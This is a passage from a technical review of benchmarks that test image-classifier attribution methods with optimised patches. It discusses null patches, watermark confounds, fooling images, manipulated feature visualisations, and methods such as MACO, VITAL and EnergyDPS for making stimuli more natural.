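Ashkan Khakzar, the first author of the patch framework, also co-wrote *AttributionLab*. In an appendix to that paper, Zhang and colleagues object that generated patches are off-distribution and that it remains unclear which parts of a patch contribute to the output and how. They conclude from the second objection that the framework provides no ground truth about which feature is relevant.

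In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) require a benchmark to supply correct attributions to check explanations against. They find that null patches only partly meet this requirement, because they see no evidence of how optimised features relate to their attributions. They also object to scores that compare whole regions, since these can miss errors inside a region, as in the example with four pixels.

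Both papers propose rival benchmarks, one using networks with hand-set weights and the other using planted triggers, which are patterns that a network has been trained to map to a chosen output.

The objections are sound for single pixels, because the optimisation controls the effect of the whole patch, and many ways of dividing credit among its pixels would fit the same measurements. Claiming that generated patches provide no ground truth at all would go too far, because running the network with and without each patch shows how much that patch changed the output. This is the evidence that Yang and colleagues say is missing, though only for the patch as a whole.

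The null patch drives the output for another class, although Yang and colleagues also describe it as having no class information. Only its effect on the output under test should be zero.

The measurements can therefore support a claim such as "this heatmap gives far too much credit to N" if the method uses a comparable reference input and the tester has checked for cancellation. They cannot show whether a heatmap has the right shape inside A.

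### Can a method find the patch for the wrong reason?

Even when the patch is the right answer, a method can highlight it without reflecting what the network does. Attribution scores may simply be higher wherever an image is bright or has sharp edges. *Feature salience* tested this possibility with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The researchers added a pale, translucent watermark to some of them and created three versions of the dataset:

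- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue.
- In the balanced version, half of the images in each class had it, so it said nothing about the class.
- In the third version, no image had it.

For each version, the team split the data in five different ways and trained five networks on each split. They measured AUROC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The networks trained on confounded data reached 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 on balanced ones, so they had learned to rely on the watermark. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

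The researchers then gave every network the same test photographs with and without the watermark. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels in the image. If attribution methods reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for the networks that relied on the watermark.

The ratio was close to 1 without the watermark and rose to about 2 with it, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution is an older relative of Guided Backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the layers while keeping its total constant.

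| Method | Watermark visible in the test image | Watermark informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |

An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar heatmaps. The presence of the watermark explained 39% of the variation in its ratio. The highest ratios came from the networks trained without watermarks.

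A second experiment changed the lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on images where lightness was a clue to the class came to depend on it, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on images where the clue was useless. Yet the importance that four of the five explanation methods assigned to lightness depended mainly on the brightness of the test image, regardless of the training data.

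Part of this follows from how some methods work. With a black reference input and black encoded as 0, Integrated Gradients tends to give bright pixels the highest scores because they are furthest from the reference. When the researchers reversed the encoding so that bright pixels had low values, the networks classified equally well, but the watermark no longer raised the ratio for Integrated Gradients. The watermark lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, while Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more importance.

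The experiment doesn't prove that all of the importance given to the watermark was wrong. It compares importance with how informative the watermark was, and a feature can change an output without being informative. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images but only 0.85 when most dogs and few cats carried the mark, so the mark clearly affected their outputs and, by the definition in the patch tests, should be given some importance. Reversing the colour encoding gave stronger evidence of a bias towards conspicuous features, because it changed the explanations so much without affecting the networks' performance.

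The study also covers only one small network design and five methods. Of these, only Integrated Gradients was among the nine that Khakzar and colleagues tested. The study provides no direct evidence about GradCAM, IBA or Extremal Perturbation.

### Why a second patch helps

A single patch on noise is easy to find without examining the network. Subtracting the plain noise from the finished image leaves only the patch, which is a perfect heatmap if the test only measures how much credit falls on the patch. Integrated Gradients does something similar when it uses the same noise as its reference. Pixels outside the patch haven't changed, so they score zero for any network, and all the credit falls inside the patch.

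A visible difference between the patch and its background can also lower a method's score. Fine noise has a sharp change at almost every pixel, so a method that responds mainly to edges might favour the background over a smooth patch. In either case, the score would partly measure how the patch looks.

The null test reduces this problem by adding a second patch, N, from the same kind of generator. N also drives a class and may be as bright and detailed as A, but it has almost no effect on the output in question. If the two patches are equally conspicuous, a method that responds only to appearance gives them equal credit, so the ratio is 1. FullGrad's score of 1.00 fits this pattern but doesn't prove that FullGrad responds only to appearance. GradCAM's score of 0.135 would be hard to achieve by appearance alone.

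But the loss doesn't force the patches to be equally conspicuous. Choosing the target classes at random should average out differences between classes, but the extra penalties apply only to N and might make it fainter in general. If N received half as much credit as A just because it was fainter, a method that ignored the network would score 0.5, slightly better than Integrated Gradients' 0.534.

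*Feature salience* recommends benchmarks whose informative features have image statistics similar to their surroundings. For patches, the tester could match the brightness and contrast of A and N, or run an edge detector on the same images to measure what score appearance alone would produce.

The two-patch test for class sensitivity handles unequal patches better, because the image stays the same and only the output being explained changes. If A is twice as conspicuous as B, a method that responds only to appearance gives A twice as much credit in both heatmaps. The heatmaps are therefore identical, and the method gets the worst possible score of 1. Extremal Perturbation scored 0.039 in this test, GradCAM 0.176 and IBA 0.191, so these three methods must have responded to something other than how the patches looked.

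## Do optimised stimuli exploit quirks that ordinary inputs never trigger?

Even if a generated patch is the correct explanation for the network's output on its own image, it may reveal little about how well attribution methods work on photographs. The patch might raise the "espresso" score through computations that no photograph of espresso triggers. An attribution method could then explain the patched image correctly and fail on the photograph, or the reverse, because the two scores would come from different parts of the network.

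### Why the search leaves the training data

Training adjusts the weights only in response to the training images. Suppose a class score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training image. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂, so it is also zero, and w₂ keeps its random starting value unless training penalises large weights. That value has no effect on accuracy for images where x₂ is zero, but a program that optimises the input also changes x₂, in whichever direction raises the score.

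Many leftover weights can add up to a large effect. Suppose a network has learned a weight of 2 for one useful input, while 100 inputs that were always zero in training have kept weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If every input can range from −1 to 1, the useful one can raise the score by at most 2, while the others can raise it by 10 in total. In the highest-scoring stimulus, most inputs therefore have values they never had in training.

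Every pixel varies across real photographs, but some combinations of pixel values rarely occur. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network trained on photographs learns little about how to respond to large alternating differences between them. This may partly explain why Olah and colleagues got high-frequency noise when they optimised pixels freely.

### Confident predictions for unrecognisable images

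*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that searching for images that a network classifies with high confidence can produce images that people can't recognise. In most of the experiments, an evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a collection of images and kept, for each class, the image to which the network gave the highest probability. One version changed each pixel independently. In another, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

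Fewer than 50 rounds of independent pixel changes produced images that looked like static, but a network that classifies handwritten digits assigned the target digit a probability of at least 99.99%. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds of independent changes, the median probability for the target class was 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 rounds. Using gradient steps to raise the probability also produced mostly unrecognisable images with a probability of 99.99%.

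Many of the patterned images contained some evidence for their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". These details often appeared many times in one image, and removing some of the copies slightly lowered the probability the network assigned to the class. The network apparently added up local evidence regardless of whether the arrangement made sense.

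Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only learns which class is most probable for a given image. It divides all possible images among its classes, so the region for "baseball" can be much larger than the part occupied by photographs of baseballs. An image can therefore lie deep inside the region but far from any photograph. A model that also estimated how probable the image itself was could give less weight to its predictions for improbable images.

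The team also retrained the networks with the evolved images as an extra class. This gave the digit network no protection, even after 15 rounds of evolving new images and retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median probability for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned the new class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of image generator. It had learned to detect the generator's style, so the lower probabilities don't show that it had stopped relying on isolated details.

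A high target output is therefore no evidence that a patch resembles its class. Any lack of resemblance matters for an attribution test only if the network also processes the patch differently from a photograph.

### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, studied whole-image stimuli that researchers optimise to learn what a unit responds to. They began by altering networks to make these images misleading. Their first alteration, which they call a fooling circuit, makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs, but its optimised stimulus shows a doughnut.

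The circuit takes the activation F of an existing feather unit and the activation D of an existing doughnut unit. It also uses a small added classifier whose output E is 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones. The new unit A combines them as follows, where k is a constant at least as large as D and F:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100, D is 3 and F is 8. For a photograph, B is max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and C is max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A equals F. For a synthetic image, B is 3 and C is 0, so A equals D. When optimisation starts from noise, the image remains synthetic at every step, so the optimisation follows the gradient of the doughnut unit.

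The classifier classified 99.49% of the test images correctly. Adding a circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet network, lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The researchers could rearrange the entire layer's optimised images or make a unit's image show the Mona Lisa.

Their other alteration, which needs no classifier, adds units whose bias is so negative that they stay at zero for all natural images and become active only when activations are unusually high. Optimised stimuli usually drive a unit far above the level photographs reach, so the added units affect only those stimuli. In a ResNet-50, this made the optimised images for all 512 units of a layer almost identical without changing the network's accuracy.

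These alterations show that what a unit's optimised stimulus depicts need not match what the unit responds to in photographs. The stimulus is still a valid test of an attribution method, because A's activation on the doughnut image does come from the doughnut, and a heatmap that highlights it is correct. But it would be wrong to infer that A also responds to doughnuts in photographs, or that a method that explains the doughnut image correctly will also be right about feathers.

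### Comparing the layers

Few networks contain such a trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary Inception-V1. If the optimised stimulus for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. They chose ten classes at random, produced ten optimised images for each and used rank correlation to compare the activations layer by layer. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the average similarity between photographs of different classes.

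In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between optimised images and photographs of the same class was close to 0. In those layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to optimised cats as to photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural ones.

The low similarity in the earliest layers is unsurprising, because a stimulus can have different colours and textures from a photograph and still contain the right object parts. Low similarity in the middle layers is stronger evidence of quirks, since those layers should respond to object parts. But quirks may not explain all of the difference there. Photographs of cats often contain sofas and floors, which make the photographs resemble each other without contributing to the "cat" score. An image that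 showed only what raised the score would lack this background and so look less typical.

A reviewer asked whether the optimised images failed the comparison only because they were off-distribution. The team recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. Within each collection, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The team concludes that a simple shift in the data cannot explain the gap, unless the shift is much larger for optimised images than for NINCO.

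However, this control compares unusual photographs with each other. It shows that the network processes them consistently, but not that it processes them like ImageNet photographs. A closer control would compare ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same class, as the team did with the optimised images.

### What the theorem proves

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from optimised images alone. They treat a unit as a function f that maps an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest outputs, along with both output values, and must then predict f(x) for a new image x.

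Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half their difference. The theorem is that no prediction rule has a better guarantee, even if the user knows that f is a neural network. For any rule and any f, there is another function of the same kind, with the same two optimised images, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some point.

Two functions of a single pixel x can have the same optimised images but respond differently to the inputs between them. Suppose the lowest output is 0 at x = 0 and the highest is 1 at x = 1. One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. The other rises steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. At x = 0.5 their outputs are 0 and 1, so the user can't tell from the images alone whether the output is closer to the lowest value or the highest, and any prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for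 one of the functions.

The result also holds for functions that never decrease, like the two in the example. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error is at least a quarter of the range. Exact prediction is possible if f is constant or a straight line with a single input.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the large error may occur at only one point. It also covers networks that fit their training data as well as possible, but the rival function in the proof may have different training data. The theorem therefore doesn't account for knowledge about the training data, such as that a network learned from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe the typical case as an open problem, but note that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could produce.

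An attribution test is different because the tester has the entire network and can run it with and without the patch, so they don't need to infer the network's behaviour from the patch alone. The theorem therefore doesn't affect whether the patch is the correct answer on its own image. But it is a reason not to assume that a network will respond to a photograph as it does to the patch.

### Measurements on newer networks

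The gap between optimised and ordinary inputs depends partly on how the stimulus is made. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise and adds constraints to the optimisation. Its images correlated highly with natural images across the layers, even more than natural images correlated with each other. The starting photograph probably accounts for much of this, so the result is weak evidence about patches that begin as random values.

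*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) measured the gap on five ImageNet networks, two of them vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and process the relationships among them. It compared the standard method of Olah and colleagues, which optimises the strengths of the waves that make up an image, with a new method that matches the network's activations to those for real photographs. The table shows how many images the network assigned to the intended class, and their FID, a measure of distance from real photographs (lower is closer).

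| Network | Standard: intended class | Standard: distance | VITAL: intended class | VITAL: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.30% | 422.44 | 99.90% | 58.79 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.07% | 59.60 | 99.97% | 3.92 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.53% | 1.63 | 99.93% | 0.27 |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 25.30% | 990.51 | 99.80% | 126.29 |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | 17.03% | 1983.09 | 89.60% | 147.33 |

The distances can be compared only within a row, because their scale varies so much between networks. In every row, the standard images are at least six times as far from real photographs as the VITAL images are, partly because VITAL optimises a similar quantity. In the last hidden layer, the standard images for five dog breeds collapsed onto a single point away from all the real photographs, which formed a separate cluster for each breed.

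The standard method maximises the class score, but an image that raises its own class's score can raise another class's score even more, which could explain the method's low percentages. A patch test that checks only the target output would accept such an image.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that an optimisation can reach a prediction without using what supported it in the photograph. The method optimises a series of masks of different sizes, each of which keeps part of a photograph and replaces the rest with a plain colour, to make the class score as high as possible at every size. The average of the masks is a heatmap, which did better than all the competing methods in an insertion test. This test adds pixels to a black image in the order given by the heatmap, and the class probability should rise quickly.

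They then gave the program an all-black image and a target class. The masks produced that class for 92.8% to 100% of the targets on five convolutional networks and for 99.5% on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the evidence must have come from the masks.

The team also tested which parts of the network the masks relied on. For each photograph, they switched off the channels in a late layer that contributed most to the original prediction, one at a time, until its probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

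ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with all channels on

ρ is the fraction of a heatmap's score that remains after switching off the channels that supported the original prediction, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 gives a ρ of 0.4. The optimised masks kept most of their score, with a ρ of 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. For the other methods, ρ was between 0.357 and 0.458. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any method.

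On the transformer, a version of this test that masks parts of the image gave similar ratios for the optimised masks (0.453) and two established methods (0.467 and 0.462). The evidence for rerouting in transformers therefore comes mainly from the black images and differences in activations.

Similarity of activations is hard to interpret on its own. In the last block of VGG16, activations for the optimised masks had a cosine similarity of 0.344 with those for the intact photograph, where 1 means the same pattern. For Integrated Gradients it was lower, at 0.260, although nobody had optimised its heatmap to raise the output. Low similarity may just mean that the selected pixels make a strange picture. This possibility also weakens the layer comparison by Geirhos and colleagues as evidence that optimised images exploit a special route.

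Optimising an input doesn't always cause rerouting. Extremal Perturbation also optimises a mask, but limits it to smooth regions, and its ρ was in line with the other methods, at 0.368 on VGG16 and 0.408 on ResNet50. Masks also differ from generated patches because they are meant to explain a photograph, and rerouting makes that explanation wrong. A patch has no earlier prediction to preserve, so the attribution method has to explain whatever route the network takes.

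### Quirk or real feature?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that a network's response to an adversarial example can come from what it learned, rather than from a quirk unrelated to its learning. They argued that images contain patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. A network trained for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attack can reverse them with small changes.

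Their main experiment ran as follows:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly so that a trained network classifies it as "cat". To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat" and do the same with the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

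The new training set looks entirely mislabelled to a person, yet the network trained on it classified ordinary images far more accurately than chance. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the network could have learned to do this only from the alterations, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

In one version, they chose the new class at random. In another, they gave every class a fixed substitute, so that all dog images might be labelled "cat". The second version is the stricter test, because a network that learned to recognise the dogs visible in those images would call real dogs "cat" and do worse than chance.

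The main replies appeared in the same year. Gabriel Goh found that in the version with random labels, some of the accuracy could come from ordinary visible features that the alterations had slightly strengthened, but he found no such effect in the version with fixed substitutes. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from unaltered images with wrong labels, if those labels are another network's mistakes. The labels then carry information about what the other network has learned, so success in the experiment doesn't depend on anything special about adversarial patterns.

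Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on them, with the wrong labels, learned nothing useful about ordinary images. So although some adversarial patterns are features of the data, others exploit only the network they were built to fool.

The patterned images of Nguyen and colleagues also seem to be a mixture. The team tested the images on a second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On ImageNet, the second network gave an average of 64.4% of the images the same label as the original network did, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. But both networks gave that label a probability of at least 99% for only 6.1% of the images. When the two networks had different designs, only about a fifth of the labels matched.

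If a patch placed on noise raises the "espresso" score, the network used the patch. The patch can therefore provide a correct answer for testing a heatmap, whether or not its pattern has anything to do with espresso. Zhang and colleagues, citing Ilyas and colleagues, warn that a heatmap may seem reasonable even though the network uses other features. Conversely, a heatmap that highlights an odd-looking patch may be right.

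If an optimised patch exploits a pattern that is predictive in ordinary images, the network probably uses that pattern on photographs too. A pattern that works on only one network may never occur in a photograph. A tester could estimate the mix of these two kinds of pattern by running each patch on independently trained networks, although the original network might still use a pattern on photographs even if it fails to transfer.

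### What a single counterexample refutes

Khakzar and colleagues defend their strange images by arguing that the claims they test are universal. If a method is claimed to give no credit to any null feature on any input, then one null feature that receives credit refutes the claim, even if the image doesn't resemble a photograph.

Zhang and colleagues use the same logic for networks with weights set by hand. They define a method as faithful for a set of networks if its score M stays at or above a threshold γ on every one of them:

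M(f) ≥ γ for every network f in the set

A lower score on one network is enough to show that the method doesn't qualify. But because a high score on one network doesn't establish how the method will perform on others, the paper presents its benchmark as a sanity check and warns that a full evaluation based only on designed networks could be biased.

The argument is valid but applies to fewer cases than the table of null scores might suggest. The counterexample has to meet the axiom's conditions exactly, and null patches usually keep a small effect. A method whose developers never claimed the null-player axiom can also fail the test without contradicting anything they said. The axioms of Integrated Gradients, for example, don't cover a null patch that affects the output at partial strength.

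The refutation also does not show how often the method fails. Suppose method X is wrong about 2% of photographs and 60% of patches, while method Y is wrong about 20% of photographs and 5% of patches. Neither method is right about every input. A test with patches would rank Y first, but X is the better choice for photographs.

A fooling circuit could produce such a reversal. Suppose its route for synthetic images is linear, while its route for photographs levels off once the evidence is strong. The plain gradient would then be accurate on every optimised stimulus but would often miss the evidence in photographs. A weaker version of this could occur in ordinary networks, since there is evidence that they also process the two kinds of image differently.

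Strange inputs can also change what a test measures. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) examine tests that slightly alter an image and penalise an attribution method if its heatmap changes. Random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. If the network's output has changed, a different heatmap may be correct, so the test may penalise the attribution method for the network's weakness. Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing only inputs that the network scores similarly.

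Patch tests avoid this error because they compare a heatmap with the output on the same image. They still have the ranking problem, because an average over patches weights each method's errors by how often they occur on patches.

### Do the rankings carry over?

Khakzar's dissertation provides one comparison, because it evaluates six methods in both the null test and the experiment with blurred ImageNet photographs. The same three methods ranked highest in both, which would happen by chance one time in 20. But their order was reversed, and the rank correlation across all six methods is 0.6, which a random order would match or exceed about one time in eight.

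Zhang and McMillan, a different team, used 3,000 ImageNet photographs to test five of the nine methods from the null test. The table shows their insertion and deletion scores on ResNet50, with deleted pixels painted black.

| Method | Null patch (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.516 | 0.149 |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
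| GradCAM++ | 0.452 | 0.553 | 0.142 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.257 | 0.125 |

The null test's rank correlation is again 0.6 with insertion but −0.8 with deletion. The correlations are the same on VGG16. Extremal Perturbation, which has the best null score, comes last in the deletion test.

The two photograph tests, insertion and deletion, rank heatmaps differently, so the null test has no single photograph ranking to predict. Both also alter the photographs, and their results depend on the shape of the heatmap. Insertion, which agrees with the null test, favours smooth heatmaps that reveal a connected part of the object. Deletion may favour scattered pixels, because blacking them out spreads damage across the whole picture.

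This evidence somewhat supports choosing a method such as GradCAM over the plain gradient to find which region of a photograph mattered. The null scores of Extremal Perturbation and GradCAM aren't a good reason to prefer the former, and the evidence doesn't extend to the importance of single pixels. Each comparison included only five or six methods, so even the broad grouping could change if more were added.

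A more direct check would gradually replace the noise around the patches with a photograph, optimising the patches again at each step so that the null patch stays null. If the methods kept the same order throughout, the noise background could not be the reason for the ranking, but the patches themselves would still be unlike anything in a photograph.

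## What makes an optimised stimulus more trustworthy?

A tester who wants patches that resemble photographs can either change the optimisation or leave it as it is, check every finished patch and discard those that fail. Changing the optimisation mainly addresses stimuli that exploit quirks, while checking the patches mainly addresses errors in the ground truth.

### Fixing the frequency spectrum

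Optimised images often contain far more fine detail than photographs. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found this excess in a vision transformer but not in older networks such as VGG. Its remedy, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. The optimisation can therefore move the waves that make up fine detail but can't make them stronger than in a typical photograph.

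An optimised image is less likely to reflect a quirk of one network if other networks also recognise it. The team showed images optimised for three networks to six other classifiers. For the images made on a ResNet, these classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of cases, compared with 20% to 64% for images made with the standard method of Olah and colleagues.

In one experiment, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and guessed which would activate a class unit more. People who had studied MACO images did significantly better than those who had studied standard ones. The standard images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

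Görgün and colleagues, a rival team, report less favourable results for MACO. On ResNet50, the network assigned 29.43% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 21.30% for the standard method. On DenseNet121, MACO did worse than the standard method, with 9.20% against 15.53%.

More natural images also tend to increase the output less. MACO crops the image at random and adds noise during optimisation. When Fel and colleagues left out both steps, the average class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the distance from real photographs rose from 208 to 325. They also warn that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature the network relies on.

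MACO also helps with the null test. If patches A and N have the same magnitudes, they have about the same contrast and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. This removes much of the difference in how conspicuous they are, although one patch may still concentrate its detail in a few sharp edges.

### Matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, constrains the network's activations instead of the waves. It compares the activations in each channel with those for about 50 photographs of the class:

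1. Sort the channel's activations for each photograph and average the sorted lists.
2. Rank the channel's activations for the generated image.
3. Give each position in the generated image the value of the same rank from the averaged list, and use these values as targets.
4. Change the image to reduce the squared difference between its activations and the targets.

Suppose a channel responds to noses and has three positions. Photographs of dogs typically produce one high value, so the sorted list is 0, 0, 6. An image covered in noses produces 6, 6, 6, and its loss is (36 + 36 + 0) / 3 = 24. The optimisation therefore removes two of the noses but can place the remaining one anywhere. This suppresses the repeated details seen in Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images.

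Görgün and colleagues tested the images on CLIP, a separate network trained on pictures with captions. For images made on ResNet50, CLIP recognised the class in 66.62% of VITAL's images, 12.87% of MACO's and 6.73% of the standard ones, compared with 69.11% of real photographs. A VITAL image takes about 40 seconds to make, and a MACO image takes 23 to 28 seconds.

VITAL doesn't maximise the class score directly, so a tester using it for patch tests would have to add the loss terms that make a patch null. VITAL's version for single units weights activations by their relevance according to LRP, which is itself an attribution method. A benchmark made with that version could favour LRP and related methods, so the tester should use the version without relevance scores.

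### Searching inside a learned generator

A stronger constraint is to search only among the pictures that a trained image generator can produce. In 2016, Anh Nguyen and colleagues used a generator that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. They looked for the code z that solves

maximise a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖

Here G(z) is the picture, a is the target output, and the penalty discourages extreme codes. The weights of both networks stay fixed. Deep image prior, by contrast, uses an untrained generator.

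Newer methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for such a model until the resulting picture activates the chosen units. This limits the search to pictures that a prompt can produce. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many units respond to patterns that are hard to put into words.

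Their own method, EnergyDPS, does without the prompt. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished picture, and the program runs the network under study on this prediction. It then shifts the noisy image along the gradient of the target activation. In theory, a picture x appears with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is its probability among natural images, s(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose 90% of natural images have an activation of 0 and 10% have an activation of 2. With β = 1, the more active images make up 45% of the results, and with β = 2 they make up 86%. A picture that never occurs naturally has p(x) = 0, so it never appears, however strongly it would activate the unit.

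Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on DINOv3, a recent vision network. Their targets were 100 activation patterns that an auxiliary network had extracted from one of DINOv3's layers. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation, so that no method could look better just by activating the targets less. DiffExplainer is an earlier method that optimises prompts, and QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality.

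| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

The ratings come from only four people, who judged how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept. Like the quality measures, they don't show that the network used everything in the picture. EnergyDPS is also slower than direct optimisation and needs more memory.

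### Content that the network doesn't need

Suppose a generator produces a patch for "espresso" that shows a cup and a spoon. The spoon may be there because the network responds to it, or because spoons often appeared beside cups in the generator's training photographs. Fel and colleagues think the two influences can't be separated, so they avoid learned generators.

VITAL uses no generator, but its reference photographs have a similar influence. Görgün and colleagues measured this by adding photographs of other classes to the reference set:

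| Photographs from other classes | ResNet50 assigns the intended class | CLIP recognises the class | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 66.62% | 58.79 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.03% | 72.73 |
| 10 | 99.83% | 56.20% | 86.73 |
| 20 | 99.93% | 47.30% | 113.30 |

The reference photographs clearly changed what the images showed, but ResNet50 classified the images almost perfectly throughout. A tester who looked only at the network's predictions would miss the irrelevant content.

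Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they gave EnergyDPS the second goal of matching a fixed text. Across four images, the match with the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed visibly, while the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They acknowledge that a preference for natural images can also hide unnatural patterns that the network uses.

Extra content is less of a problem in a patch test than in a study of what a unit detects, because the tester can still measure the effect of the whole patch. But if the patch includes a spoon that the network ignores, it is harder to say which of the patch's pixels matter. A strong prior can therefore make the ground truth within the patch less certain, even as it makes the stimulus more natural.

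A strong prior can also make a null patch harder to find. A natural-looking baboon will probably raise the scores for other monkey classes as well. If the pixels were unconstrained, the optimisation might cancel this effect with a faint pattern elsewhere in the patch, but a strong prior may rule that pattern out. Choosing unrelated classes reduces this problem.

All the gains above come from whole images. A patch on noise still has an unnatural border and background, so the benefit for patch tests could be smaller.

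### Using a network that is harder to fool

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after an attack has altered them. In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed that gradient steps on a classifier trained this way can produce recognisable objects without a separate generator. Small, meaningless patterns influence such a network less, so the optimisation has to make larger changes that look meaningful to people.

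The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary images. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks of five designs. For ResNet-50, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.35% to 36.11% but lowered it on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.15% to 56.25%. Training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images avoided this loss, giving 77.31% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 69.02% on attacked images.

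Adversarial training produces a different network even when accuracy doesn't drop, and attribution methods may work better or worse on it. Nourelahi and colleagues tested nine attribution methods by comparing their heatmaps with boxes around the main object. Gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, found the object significantly more often on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Methods related to GradCAM and methods that perturb the image showed no significant difference.

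A null test on an adversarially trained network could therefore make the plain gradient look better than it would on an ordinary network. Boxes are an imperfect measure, but the finding is reason enough not to use one network as a stand-in for another. If the network in use was itself adversarially trained, this objection doesn't apply, and the tester gets more natural stimuli with no extra effort.

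### Measuring every null patch

In the null test by Khakzar and colleagues, the remaining effect averaged 7.12% of the output, but a few patches could have had a much larger effect. If 90 patches changed the output by 1% and 10 changed it by 62.2%, the average would also be 7.12%, but a heatmap that gave those 10 patches a lot of credit could be right.

The tester should therefore measure each patch separately and compare its effect with the contribution of A. For one input, the remaining effect is

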